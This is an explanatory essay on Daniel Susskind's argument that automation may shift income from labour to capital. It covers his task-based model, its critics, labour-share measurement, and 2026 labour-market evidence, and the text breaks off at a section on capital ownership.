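# Daniel Susskind on the distribution problem and the shift of income from labour to capital

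## What is the distribution problem?

The distribution problem is the economist Daniel Susskind's name for the question of how a society can share out its prosperity if paying people for their work does this less well than it used to. Susskind is a research professor at King's College London and a former policy adviser in the British government. He discussed the problem at book length in *A World Without Work* (2020). He returned to it in *What Will Remain for People to Do* (2025), a paper about the paid tasks that people might keep if machines could do all of them better, and in a series of public lectures at Gresham College in London between September 2025 and May 2026.

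### How one household gets its income

Suppose one member of a couple earns $57,000 a year as a bookkeeper, including pension contributions and other benefits, and the couple's only other income is $3,000 a year in dividends from shares they own. The $57,000 is labour income, and the $3,000 is capital income, which people receive for owning something. If every household were like this one, the labour share (the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits) would be 95 per cent. In any real country it is a good deal lower, and much of the rest goes to households that own far more.

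The bookkeeper has another asset, the skills she can sell to an employer, which economists call human capital. The couple can sell their shares, spread the money over fifty companies or leave it to their children, but nobody can separate her skills from her. Suppose the firm buys software that does the accounts for $5,000 a year. Her skills lose much of their market value, and she cannot exchange them for a stake in the software company. The country is no poorer, because the accounts still get done, and for less money. But money that used to reach this family as a salary now goes to the owners of the building firm and the owners of the software, and perhaps to customers through lower prices.

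Carlsson-Szlezak (2020), in *Book Interview*, put it to Susskind that lower prices spread the gains to people who own no capital, since cars have become cheaper and safer without making carmakers hugely profitable. Susskind agreed about cars and electronics, but replied that education and health care have become more expensive, particularly in the United States, and that falling prices are little use to someone without a good enough income. He also conceded that the book doesn't treat the point systematically. Cheaper goods could make up much of the bookkeeper's loss if she finds another job at $50,000, but not if she finds no work.

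### The argument in five steps

Susskind tells the story in terms of a pie, the usual economist's picture of total output. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Economic growth has made the pie large enough, in principle, for everyone to live on.
2. Technological progress will make it larger still.
3. Most people get their slice through a job, which is their main or only source of income.
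4. Machines may reduce the demand for people's work, so that jobs no longer provide everyone with a decent slice.
5. The main economic problem therefore becomes how to share the pie, and no longer how to enlarge it.

In *A World Without Work*, an April lecture with the same title as his book, Susskind (2026) traced the growth of the world economy over two thousand years. If the world's output had been divided equally at the start of the first century AD, each person would have received a few hundred of today's dollars a year. A thousand years later, the shares would have been about the same size. Today each would be worth about $11,000 to $12,000. (The book's figure was $10,720, based on output of $80.7 trillion and a population of 7.53 billion.) Susskind's argument requires only modest future growth. He points out in the book that growth of 2 per cent a year would make our children twice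 as rich as we are, and growth of 1 per cent would do the same for our grandchildren.

In the lecture, Susskind said that between 1700 and 2000 the British economy grew 113-fold, the Japanese 171-fold, the Brazilian almost 1,700-fold, the Australian over 2,000-fold, the Canadian about 8,000-fold and the American over 15,000-fold. These figures are for whole economies, and the countries that grew most also had far more inhabitants by the end of the period. Whether there is enough to go round depends on output per head. According to the book, world output rose nearly 300-fold while output per head rose about thirteen-fold, which is still an enormous increase after millennia of almost no growth.

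If people depend on jobs and demand for their work falls, a poor economy would have a distribution problem as much as a rich one. Susskind can call sharing the *main* problem, and call himself an optimist, because of his claims about the pie. He thinks sharing is a far better problem to have than the one our ancestors faced, how to produce enough.

### Is there enough to share?

An average of $11,500 a year is about $32 a day. Households could not spend all of it, since some output has to replace worn-out machines and buildings, but it is still far above the old poverty line. The problem is that output is unevenly spread between countries. In a world of two countries with equal populations, one producing $22,000 a head and the other $1,000, the average would be $11,500, in the middle of Susskind's range. The richer country's government could use taxes to give all its citizens a comfortable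 life, but even a perfectly equal division in the poorer country would leave everyone on $1,000.

This matters because Susskind expects the state to do the sharing, and a state normally taxes and pays the people within its own borders. The claim that the pie is already large enough looks sound for Britain or the United States. In the poorest countries, production remains the main problem unless rich countries send them money on a scale that no national welfare system provides for. Susskind partly allows for this in the book with an important qualification, writing that humanity has "at least in principle" come very close to solving the old problem.

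The claim that technology will enlarge the pie further is easier to defend, though AI has not contributed much so far. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate that the boom in building data centres had by itself raised US output by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it had raised output by about 0.6 per cent. These estimates are small partly because Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra investment consists of imports, which do not add to US output.

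But those percentages measure spending, both by firms buying chips and buildings and by shareholders who buy more because they feel richer. Furman left out any gain from AI making the economy more productive, which is the gain Susskind's argument depends on. Furman writes only that the signs of such a gain are "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect on productivity growth small so far, and they think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

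In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 冯 (2026) quotes Furman's estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Furman expects more to come. He thinks growth in labour productivity, the output from an hour's work, can rise from 1.5 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent, but he dismisses the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is gloomier in the same article. He calculates that American firms in 2026 are getting less output from the same workers and equipment.

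Even Furman's modest forecast would be more than enough for Susskind's argument. At 2.5 per cent a year, output per hour doubles in about 28 years; at 1.5 per cent it takes about 47. The small gains so far matter more for judging when the distribution problem will arrive. Machines that have barely raised national productivity have probably not replaced much labour either, so there is little evidence that the problem has arrived. The worrying possibility is that technology becomes good enough to push people out of jobs but not good enough to make the country much richer. The distribution problem would then come without the abundance that makes Susskind hopeful about it.

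### The case for more growth

The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *When work is no longer the benchmark* (December 2024) quotes Susskind as saying "We have solved one problem – how to make the pie bigger". Yet his book *Growth: A Reckoning*, published the same year, defends growth against people who want to end it, while asking societies to steer it in less damaging directions. Publicity for his next book, *What Should My Children Do* (Penguin Random House), includes praise for *Growth* from Andy Haldane, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, who calls growth "perhaps the most important economic issue facing us today".

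That last version is too strong, and he does not always put it that way. In the 2020 book he writes that humanity has come close to solving the problem, and in the April 2026 lecture he says that technological progress will solve it during this century. In *Work, Out of Reach*, Susskind (2026) told his audience in February that average real wages in Britain had hardly risen for 17 or 18 years, the longest such stretch since the Napoleonic Wars. Few people who have lived through that would say the problem of growth has been solved.

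The two positions fit together if "solved" means that humanity has learned how to produce enough, not that it can stop trying to. The case for growth is then about the present, especially in poor countries, while the claim about distribution is about where rich economies are heading. That claim gives no reason to care less about production now, because it depends on continued growth to make generous sharing affordable.

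### A scenario for later in the century

Machines have mostly not left people without work, despite centuries of fear that they would. Technology pushed workers out of some tasks but raised the demand for them at others. In *The Economics of Work and Technology*, Susskind (2025) calls this period, in which there has always been enough work for people to do, the "Age of Labour". The distribution problem arises in full when that age ends.

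For now, Susskind expects frictional rather than structural technological unemployment. In the frictional kind, jobs exist, but displaced people lack the skills, live in the wrong place or stay out of work because the available jobs clash with their sense of who they are. In the February lecture he compared them to Tantalus, who in Greek myth stands up to his chin in water that drains away whenever he tries to drink. Structural technological unemployment is more serious because there is too little demand for human work to keep everyone in well-paid jobs. In the written text of the same lecture, Susskind admits that the distinction means little to someone who is out of work. It matters a great deal to governments, however, because the two problems need different responses. Training can help a displaced bookkeeper into a job that exists, but Susskind (2026), in the May lecture on education,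 calls more schooling an ineffective response to a shortage of work.

Susskind already sees a mild form of the distribution problem in the gap between high and low wages. Technological unemployment, he writes in the book, is "simply a more extreme version of that story", one in which some workers end up with nothing. This makes the argument somewhat relevant today, even if structural unemployment never comes. But the wage gap should not count as evidence that structural unemployment is coming, because wages can also drift apart for reasons unrelated to machines, such as weaker unions or stagnant minimum wages.

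Susskind has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how capable machines will become. In 2020 he told Fitch, in an interview for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, that he was "skeptical that we will achieve AGI any time soon". In that interview, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant a machine with as wide a range of abilities as a person. In the book he also doubted a survey in which computer scientists gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years. By 2025 he was basing a paper on that supposition, with AGI now defined as machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than human beings.

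Susskind still warns, as he did in his opening Gresham lecture, *Automation Anxiety* (2025), that the leaders of AI companies have a financial interest in talking up their products. But in April 2026 he gave three reasons to take them seriously. He said that investment in AI in 2026 would be about twice the cost of the entire Apollo programme. Talented people were also moving into the field, and by 2022 computer science accounted for as large a share of American bachelor's degrees as all the humanities combined. Finally, the systems were improving so fast that researchers struggled to keep up in devising tests to measure them.

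The book's argument never needed AGI. It needed machines that do steadily more, leaving people with a shrinking set of tasks, so the change bears mostly on the timetable. In 2020 Susskind expected a shortage of skills, and not of work, to be the challenge for "the next couple of decades". In February 2026 he was prepared to say this of the next five to ten years. (He added "certainly", so he may have meant a minimum.)

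Yet Susskind has become more guarded about the outcome over the same period. In the book he argues that there will not be enough work for everyone in the twenty-first century. In April 2026 he described structural unemployment as possible but by no means inevitable. His 2025 paper contains one reason for caution, which is that even if machines were better at everything, some tasks might still be left to people because it would be wasteful to let human labour stand idle. But Susskind finds no economic law that guarantees those tasks would pay enough to live on.

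## Why might wages stop sharing out prosperity?

Whether people could earn a living from the tasks left to them depends on the demand for their work, which machines affect in two ways. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people to do it, which Susskind calls the substituting force. Machines also raise the demand for people at tasks that haven't been automated yet, which he calls the complementing force. In the Age of Labour, the complementing force has generally been stronger.

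Susskind doubts that this will last because of what he calls task encroachment, the gradual spread of machines into tasks that only people could do before. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers could take over only routine tasks, those whose rules people can spell out. In *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, Susskind (2017) lists some predictions of this kind that quickly failed. The 2003 paper gave driving a car as a task that computers could not take over, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. In 2015 Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that did so came out the same year. Newer systems find their own patterns in data, so a machine can recognise a bird without anyone explaining how people do it.

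### Three ways machines create work

In his April 2026 lecture, Susskind divides the complementing force into three effects. The productivity effect helps workers directly. A satnav helps taxi drivers find their way around an unfamiliar town, and if fares fall as a result, people take more taxis and demand for drivers rises. This effect ends once software can drive the taxi more cheaply and safely than a person, because a driver's skill with a satnav then has no market value.

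In chess, people were at first useful partners to machines, but later machines no longer needed them. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov took comfort in the idea that a person and a machine together would beat any machine alone. Such teams did so at an online tournament in 2005. But in 2017 Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and beat the best existing chess program without losing any of a hundred games. A human partner adds nothing to a machine like that. Chess is unusual, though, in having fixed rules and a clear winner, and few jobs consist of a single task of that kind.

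In the bigger pie effect, technology makes the country richer, people spend more, and businesses need more workers to produce what they buy. Susskind answers that machines may do that work instead. British farming produces about five times as much as it did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and British manufacturing produces about 150 per cent more than in 1948 with 40 per cent of the workers. So an industry can grow for a very long time without creating jobs. The same doesn't follow for the country as a whole, because most of the people who would once have worked on farms and in factories found jobs elsewhere.

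Displaced workers found new jobs through the changing pie effect. As people get richer they buy different things, and some of those things need human labour. Nobody in the 1780s could have guessed that a national health service would one day employ more people than the number of men then working on the country's farms. Susskind fears that machines will be better placed to do the new tasks too. He points out that AT&T, the most valuable American company in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Apple, the most valuable in 2018, had only 132,000. This comparison is weakened by the fact that AT&T ran most of the country's telephone network with its own staff, whereas Apple pays other firms, whose workers aren't on its payroll, to assemble its phones. The same lecture gives better evidence: industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only half a per cent of American employment.

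All three effects depend on what Susskind calls the superiority assumption, the belief that people will be better placed than machines to do whatever tasks are newly in demand. *Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2021) cites a case in which the substituting force has already outweighed these effects across a whole economy. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

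### A model with two kinds of capital

The 2017 paper states the argument mathematically. Every good in the model needs two inputs, as a restaurant meal needs an oven and a cook. Susskind calls a machine like the oven, which cannot do the cook's work, traditional capital, and a machine that can, such as a robot cook, advanced capital. (In *A World Without Work* he uses "traditional capital" more broadly, for any asset that people can own and earn an income from, so there the term would include the robot.) Better ovens help both human and robot cooks, while better robots compete with human cooks.

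The labour share follows in four steps:

1. Line up all the tasks that either people or advanced capital could do, from the simplest at 0 to the most complex at 1. The further along the line a task lies, the better people are at it relative to machines.
2. Firms use whichever is cheaper for each task. Machines therefore do everything up to a cut-off, which Susskind writes as ī, and people do everything beyond it. At ī itself the two cost the same.
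3. A fixed fraction of the price of every good pays for the task that a person or a robot does. Susskind writes this fraction as ψ, the Greek letter psi. The remaining 1 − ψ pays for traditional capital.
4. Consumers spend equally on all goods. People therefore help to make a fraction 1 − ī of what consumers buy, and they receive ψ of its price.

The labour share is therefore ψ(1 − ī). Suppose that ψ is 0.75 and that better robots move the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.6:

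| Share of national income | ī = 0.2 | ī = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour: ψ(1 − ī) | 60% | 30% |
| Advanced capital: ψī | 15% | 45% |
| Traditional capital: 1 − ψ | 25% | 25% |

The workers' share has halved, so if their number stays the same, the average wage rises only if output more than doubles. If output grows from 100 to 150, their total income falls from 60 to 45. If output grows to 250, their income rises to 75, while the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 175.

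Improvements in traditional capital, by contrast, leave the cut-off where it was, so workers' income grows in step with output. Much of the older optimism about automation relied on this effect, and on the assumption that people would keep doing the tasks that machines made more valuable.

### Why wages in the model fall to zero

So far the model shows only that workers lose ground relative to the owners of capital. In the second half of the paper, Susskind lets the economy grow, and wages fall to zero. All savings go into advanced capital, which also becomes more productive every year. In an ordinary growth model, each extra machine adds less than the one before, and the economy eventually settles into a steady state. In Susskind's model, extra machines can take over tasks that people used to do, which keeps up the return on machines. The economy cannot reach a steady state until ī reaches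 1 and people have no tasks left.

Wages fall to zero in Susskind's model because workers lose the traditional capital they need. A shrinking share of income would not be enough to cause this, since output is growing. A human cook needs an oven as much as a robot does, and the model fixes the number of ovens for ever. As robots improve, restaurants that use them can pay more for ovens, so ovens move to the robots' kitchens. Human cooks still receive the same fraction of the price of each meal, but they make fewer meals because they have fewer ovens between them. If firms could build more ovens, the pressure on wages would be weaker. People in the model also cannot become more productive. Susskind simulated the path to zero for one set of numbers, and he admits in a note that the simulation is not robust to every choice of them.

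Although this is a model of technological unemployment, everyone in it keeps working, for lower and lower wages. In the 2021 chapter, Susskind links falling wages to unemployment by explaining that weaker demand for labour can worsen pay and conditions before it reduces the number of jobs, and that some people will stop working once wages are low enough.

### Could wages rise anyway?

Acemoglu and Restrepo offer one reason for hope in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, automation makes labour cheaper, which encourages firms to invent new and more complex tasks that suit people. These tasks can replace the lost ones indefinitely. They think this distinguishes people from horses, which had no other work to move to when cars and tractors arrived. Susskind asks why cheap horses didn't lead anyone to invent new tasks for horses, and answers that there was nothing left that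 a horse could do better than a machine, however little the horse cost. People have much more to offer and can learn new work. But Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people will have the advantage in each new task, which is hard to take for granted when machines can learn new tasks too.

Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed more generally in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019) that average wages rise in the long run if machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods. Their result assumes that markets are competitive, interest rates stay steady and labour is the only input that the economy cannot produce more of. If firms can get more of everything else, only labour limits production, so the gains go to workers. Susskind's model does not meet the assumption about labour because its ovens are as scarce as its cooks. Much of the disagreement about wages therefore depends on whether something besides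 labour, most obviously land and perhaps energy, will stay scarce.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the labour share and may raise output per worker, so for a given amount of capital per worker there is a labour share at which wages peak. They estimate that the United States and eleven other rich countries all have labour shares above that level, and that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

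I would not lean on those estimates.

Autor and Kausik's formula for how wages respond to the labour share contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars. Measuring it in thousands of dollars would change the answer and could even reverse its sign, although the economy would be the same. They warn that their result assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because powerful firms can pay workers less, wages fall. And since a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, a large enough fall in the share would lower wages even in their theory.

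An essay from the research organisation Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), considers whether people might pay for things because a human made or performed them. Suppose that machine-made goods can give people up to ten units of satisfaction and human performances at most one, that people tire of both, and that one unit of human work is available. By the essay's formula, human work accounts for about 12 per cent of all spending when there are two units of machine-made goods, 52 per cent when there are five, and 99 per cent when there are ten. At that point machine-made goods are so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, while human work is as scarce as before.

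The essay still concludes that this probably won't keep the labour share high. Beaches and minerals stay scarce too. Going to a concert means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be far better. Inventors also keep finding substitutes. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. But the essay holds that in the simplest models, wages rise even as the labour share approaches zero. In that world, people could live on their pay while the owners of machines became vastly richer. Inequality would still be a problem, but a much milder one than Susskind's model predicts.

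### Work that people would keep

Susskind accepts that people would still have some work even if machines were better at everything. His 2025 paper gives three reasons, the first of which is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 20 meals, while a person can draft one contract or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could draft five contracts, while the person could draft only half of one. It is therefore efficient to leave the cooking to people, even though the machine is ten times faster at it.

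The cook may still be unable to live on the wage. The machine could make the two meals the cook makes in an hour in six minutes, so no restaurant will pay more for an hour of the cook's time than for six minutes of the machine's. If the machine rents for $20 an hour, the cook can earn at most $2 an hour. If machines are so scarce that an hour costs $300, the limit is $30. Wages in such a world depend on the price of machine time as well as on what machines can do.

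Susskind's other two reasons are preference and morality. Chess is more popular than ever, although computers play it far better, because people like to watch other people push their limits. Some also want hand-made furniture, or someone at their deathbed who feels for them. And many believe a human should pass a prison sentence or decide to fire a weapon, even if a machine would do it better. Susskind notes that tastes can change, and that moral objections based on results will weaken as machines' results improve. Even if neither happens, a country needs only a limited number of people for such work.

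### The labour market in 2026

Call centres are among the most likely places to find people losing work to AI. Their worldwide headcount has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters and is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Other white-collar work is still growing in the middle-income countries Revelio studied, so the problem looks frictional. Better jobs exist, but only 10.8 per cent of the call-centre workers who move get into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half of those who move end up in other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. But outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still expanding, according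 to the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

The American figures also point to a shift between kinds of work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would have predicted. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Firms are hiring fewer people rather than laying off workers, which hurts the young most. The researchers caution that high interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

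Other studies find smaller effects. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes employment in the occupations most exposed to AI as fairly stable. It adds that firms that adopted AI increased their staff by 10 per cent over the next two years, though firms already doing well may have been the most likely to adopt it. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* describes surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, linked to official records, which show no difference in earnings or hours for those who used chatbots. But that result covers only the two years after ChatGPT's launch, and AI has become far more capable since.

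Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, suggests why jobs have held up better than many people expected. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI did learn to read scans, yet radiologists are now in greater demand, partly because the population is ageing. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain that most jobs are bundles of tasks that somebody has to do together. A radiologist also checks the patient's history, judges how urgent the case is and signs the report. This explains well why encroachment is slow to destroy jobs, but bundling protects radiologists in the long run only if machines never learn the other tasks.

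Economists' forecasts allow for a structural problem later, though most expect a limited one. Karger and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI at 61 per cent, yet expected the economy to stay close to existing trends. If progress is rapid, and AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expect the economy to grow by about 4 per cent a year and the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

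Forecasts for the rapid scenario range from 45.5 to 61 per cent, leaving out the most extreme tenth at either end, according to HCAMag, a trade publication for personnel managers. Susskind argues in the 2021 chapter that it would be a serious problem if even 15 to 20 per cent of people were without well-paid work. In the median forecast, AI removes only about 6 per cent of today's labour force. At the pessimistic end, it removes about a fifth, assuming ageing has the same effect as in the median forecast.

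## Is income moving from labour to capital, and who owns the capital?

Susskind expects most of the income that workers lose to machines to go to people who are already well off. Chapter 8 of *A World Without Work*, "Technology and Inequality", deals with three inequalities: some workers earn far more than others, a growing share of national income goes to owners of capital, and a small group owns most of that capital.

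### Three inequalities in one sum

Suppose the best-off tenth of a country gets 30 per cent of all labour income and 70 per cent of all capital income, and the labour share is 60 per cent. This group then receives 18 per cent of national income from work (0.6 × 30) and 28 per cent from capital (0.4 × 70), or 46 per cent altogether. If the labour share falls to 30 per cent, it receives 9 per cent from work and 49 per cent from capital, or 58 per cent. The result is very different if the same people own only a tenth of the capital:

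| Labour share | Top tenth's share of all income if it gets 70% of capital income | Top tenth's share if it gets 10% of capital income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 22% |
| 30% | 58% | 16% |

The change in the group's share of total income equals the fall in the labour share multiplied by the gap between the group's share of capital income and its share of labour income. In the first case the gap is 40 percentage points, so the group's share rises by 12 points (0.3 × 40). Everyone else's share drops from 54 to 42 per cent, and output has to grow by 29 per cent before their total income is back where it started. In the second case the gap is minus 20 points, so the group's share falls by 6 points. A shift from labour to capital therefore makes a country more unequal only if ownership of capital is more concentrated than pay.

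The American labour share fell by about seven points around the start of this century. By the same calculation, with a gap of 40 points, that fall would have raised the top tenth's share of income by less than three points. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top tenth's share before tax has risen by about twelve points since 1980, though the tax economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter think that top incomes have risen much less. If the larger estimate is roughly right, most of the increase came from pay and ownership becoming more unequal.

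### Unequal pay

According to the OECD, median wages in its mostly rich member countries would have been 13 per cent higher by 2014 if they had kept up with productivity since 1995. The falling labour share explains about half of the gap, and faster pay growth for workers who already earned more than the median explains the rest.

*Exploring our latent potential* cites estimates that the head of a large British company earned 45 times as much as an average employee in 1998 and 129 times as much in 2016. Technology can widen pay gaps by making some skills more valuable and others less so, but it is a poor explanation for this rise, because computers are very unlikely to have nearly tripled the relative productivity of chief executives in eighteen years. The High Pay Centre, a British think tank, put the pay ratio at 122 to 1 for 2024–25, using the median full-time worker as its comparison.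 The methods differ, but the gap doesn't seem to have widened much since 2016.

Susskind accepts that power has a lot to do with the shift of income from labour to capital. Bookforum's *Are robots coming to take our jobs* argues that he accepts this too late and too mildly, because firms also choose technology to weaken their workers. On that view, some of the apparent effect of machines comes from who decides how to use them.

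Pay gaps can also narrow while technology advances. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that wages at the bottom of the American labour market rose quickly after 2020, when employers were short of staff. This reversed roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners. Susskind's book came out just before this, and its account of inequality gave readers no reason to expect it.

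### How far has the labour share fallen?

Economists used to treat labour's share of income as roughly constant. Autor and Salomons note in *Is Automation Labor Displacing* that Keynes called this stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939. It gave economists a reason not to worry much about machines, since workers seemed to get the same share whatever anyone invented.

*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) is the best recent survey, and updates the series for the United States, other countries and individual industries. In 2022 labour's share of American income was at its lowest since the Great Depression. The wage data behind this are good. They come mainly from a census of employers that covers about 97 per cent of non-farm payrolls, according to the paper's online appendix. Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman had earlier found that labour's share fell in 42 of the 59 countries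 with long enough records, and by about five percentage points worldwide between the early 1980s and 2012.

Conversable Economist's *Declining Labor Share* (2024) describes dips in the American labour share in the early 1980s and early 1990s, each followed by a recovery. The share fell again in the early 2000s but did not recover, settling at around 57 per cent of output, compared with 64 per cent before. It has since fallen further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share in businesses outside farming at just under 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

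The fall in labour's share of income has been less dramatic elsewhere. When Susskind was writing, the OECD had reported a fall from about 71.5 to 68 per cent across 24 countries between 1995 and 2013. Statisticians define the share in several ways, so this level can't be compared with the American one. Chrisp, Garcia Lazaro and Pearce (2023) describe a sharp fall in OECD countries from the early 1980s until the financial crisis of 2007–8, after which the average levelled off, with large differences between countries. In Britain the share fell after the 1970s but has been roughly flat since the 1990s. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the worldwide share had dropped by only 1.6 percentage points in twenty years.

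This fits poorly with the book's account. Dialogue Review's *Preparing for a world without work* summarises the book as saying that labour's share in developed countries "is declining". That was fair for the United States, but for rich countries on average, the decline had stopped about twelve years before the book appeared, and machine learning took off during the plateau that followed.

### What counts as labour income?

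Some of the fall in labour's share of income depends on how statisticians count the earnings of the self-employed. A self-employed plumber who makes $80,000 earns part of it by working and part by owning a van and tools, but no record separates the two. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared) remembers that a self-employed musician's meagre earnings felt like wages, but finds it harder to classify the earnings of someone who owns a medical practice. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that about a third of the fall in the official American figure came from the way statisticians divided such income.

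Measuring the labour share only in corporations avoids having to split the income of self-employed workers, such as plumbers, into pay and profit, but company owners can still take their pay as profit to reduce their tax. A doctor who owns a small company can cut her salary from $400,000 to $200,000 and take the rest as profit, often at a lower tax rate. The measured labour share falls, even though her work and total pre-tax income haven't changed. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the American corporate sector's labour share between 1978 and 2017 to owners doing this.

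Software causes a different measurement problem. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 on software that lasts a year. National accounts used to treat the software as a running cost, like electricity, so the firm added $90 of value and labour got 67 per cent of it. Statisticians now treat software as an investment, so the firm adds $100 and labour gets 60 per cent. As firms buy more software, the measured labour share drops. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found that treating software, research and other intellectual property this way accounts for the entire long-run decline in the American labour share.

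The decline is still real, because somebody owns the software and earns money from it. But the owner has to use part of that money to replace worn-out software. After subtracting this depreciation, the firm's net output is $90 and labour's share is 67 per cent again. Labour's share of net output is the better measure of who can afford what, and it has fallen less than the gross share.

Capital income also includes housing rent, and national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would otherwise pay. Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that housing explains most of the long-run rise in capital's net share in large rich economies. Robots did not cause high house prices, though those prices still hurt people who don't own a home.

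These corrections overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate their effect. They make the American fall in labour's share smaller than the headline figure and remove most of the fall in several other countries.

### Why did it fall?

The explanation closest to Susskind's is that machines have become cheaper. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the worldwide decline in the labour share to the falling price of equipment, especially computers. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If machines become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using more than 10 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is above one and capital's share of income rises. If firms respond by less, the elasticity is below one and the labour share rises.

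Most studies find an elasticity below one, which seems to rule this explanation out. World Economic Forum (2015) describes a response from the economist Robert Lawrence, who argues that technology has mainly made workers more productive. A worker who becomes twice as productive counts as two workers, so the economy can have more machines per person but fewer machines per *effective* worker. When the elasticity is below one, this relative scarcity of machines raises capital's share of income.

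In the standard formula, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to k raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where k is effective capital per effective worker and σ is the elasticity. For the labour share to fall from 64 to 57 per cent, this ratio has to rise by about a third. That requires k to grow more than fourfold if σ is 1.25, Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate, but to fall by a quarter if σ is 0.5. On Lawrence's account, the labour share falls because machines are relatively scarce, so the remedy would be to build more.

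Neither story involves machines taking over particular tasks, as Susskind's 2017 model does. Autor and Salomons come closer to testing that idea. They followed industries in 18 rich countries from 1970 and used productivity growth as a stand-in for automation. Industries with faster productivity growth lost jobs, but other industries added more than enough to make up for the losses. The labour share also fell in the industries with faster productivity growth, and other industries did not offset that fall. This is probably the best evidence for Susskind's view that, in the recent past, technology left plenty of work to do but still reduced workers' share of income. Its weakness is that productivity can grow for many reasons besides automation.

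Other explanations don't depend on automation. Suppose one firm pays out 70 per cent of its value added in wages and a rival pays out 40 per cent. If the rival's part of the market grows from 30 to 60 per cent, the industry's labour share falls from 61 to 52 per cent, even though each firm still pays out the same proportion in wages. Autor and others found this pattern in American data and called the winners superstar firms. Elsby and colleagues found that the labour share fell most in industries that faced the most competition from imports. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers blame workers' loss of bargaining power, and only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers still belong to a union. *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem* similarly argues that institutions and policy decide who gets the gains from higher productivity, whatever the technology.

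In 2012 the OECD attributed up to 80 per cent of the fall in labour's share of income within industries between 1990 and 2007 to productivity growth and extra capital. In 2017 the International Monetary Fund attributed about half of the fall in rich countries to technology. I'd treat half as a rough upper limit on technology's contribution, because such estimates tend to attribute to technology whatever the other measured causes don't explain, and because a superstar firm may owe its position to both better software and weak competition law.

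AI accounts for very little of this shift so far. The American labour share had reached a post-Depression low in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. AI may have contributed to the further drop by 2025, but nobody has separated its effect from those of inflation and high profits after the pandemic. If AI has lowered the share, it has more likely done so by raising the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies than by reducing wages. Higher profits lower the labour share even if no worker loses a job.

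### Who owns the capital?

Wealth is much more concentrated than pay. One reason is that a person can own any number of shares but can't work more than 24 hours a day.

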